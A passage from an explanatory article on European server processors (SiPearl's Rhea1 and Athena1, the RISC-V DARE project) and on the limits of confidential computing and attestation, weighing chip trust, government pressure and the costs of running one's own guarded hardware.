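|---|---|---|---|
| Rhea1, from the French company SiPearl | Arm | Final design went to the factory in 2025 | 80 cores, for supercomputers |
| Athena1, also from SiPearl | Arm | Sales planned for the second half of 2027 | 16 to 80 cores, for government and defence |
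| DARE, an EU-backed project with 38 partners | RISC-V | First three-year phase began in March 2025 | A general-purpose processor and two accelerators, with a €240 million budget |

Rhea1 is the most advanced, though it is years late. Its first large customer is JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The plan is for about 2,600 Rhea1 processors to provide 5 petaflops (5,000 teraflops) of computing power. JUPITER's main section already provides about 1,000 petaflops from roughly 24,000 NVIDIA chips, each of which combines a processor and a GPU. Per chip, that is

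Rhea1: 5,000 ÷ 2,600 ≈ 1.9 teraflops

NVIDIA: 1,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 42 teraflops

The comparison is unfair to Rhea1, a general-purpose processor, because GPUs specialise in this kind of arithmetic. But AI depends on that arithmetic, and no European company sells a data-centre GPU that competes with NVIDIA's. A developer who ran her model on a server with a European processor would probably still need an American GPU.

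SiPearl's Rhea1 processor cannot replace Intel or AMD chips for confidential computing because its Arm Neoverse V1 cores lack the hardware that Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture needs. A customer would also have to trust Arm, which licenses the cores to SiPearl, and TSMC, which makes the chip in Taiwan.

RISC-V would remove the need for a licence from Arm, but Francillon expects competitive RISC-V data-centre processors to take decades. John Goodacre, who worked on the first Arm server processors, told Techzine that Arm needed nearly twenty years to gain a foothold in servers. RISC-V might advance faster, since engineers can reuse much of what they learned from Arm and AI tools now speed up chip design. Even so, a government choosing servers in 2027 can't wait for it.

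A European root of trust would also be exposed to government pressure. If SiPearl certified its own chips, France could try to compel it, as the United States could try to compel AMD. A French ministry might accept that risk, but a Polish or Indian one might not.

### Hardware in a guarded building

Owning and guarding the servers is the alternative that already works. BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, chose a version of this in 2025 when it ordered a Google cloud system that runs in BWI's own data centres, disconnected from Google's network.

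The developer would gain more from installing and guarding her own server than from a better attestation scheme. If she installs the server herself, she doesn't need a signature to identify it, so a forged certificate is useless against her. Locks and guards make it harder to attach equipment to the memory, which is how the TEE.fail attack worked. ANSSI still encourages confidential computing on dedicated machines, as a second barrier in case someone breaks into the host software.

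She would pay for the GPUs even when they were idle, and for the building, staff and spare parts. She would still have to trust the chips. Keeping the server off the internet makes a hidden function much harder to use, but she has to bring in firmware updates. Installing them quickly exposes her to a malicious update signed by the chipmaker, while waiting leaves the server with any flaws the update would have fixed.

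Owning the hardware also protects only the owner. If the developer sold access to her model, her customers would send their data to a machine they could not inspect. They would have to trust her or ask for an attestation report, which would come from the same chipmakers.
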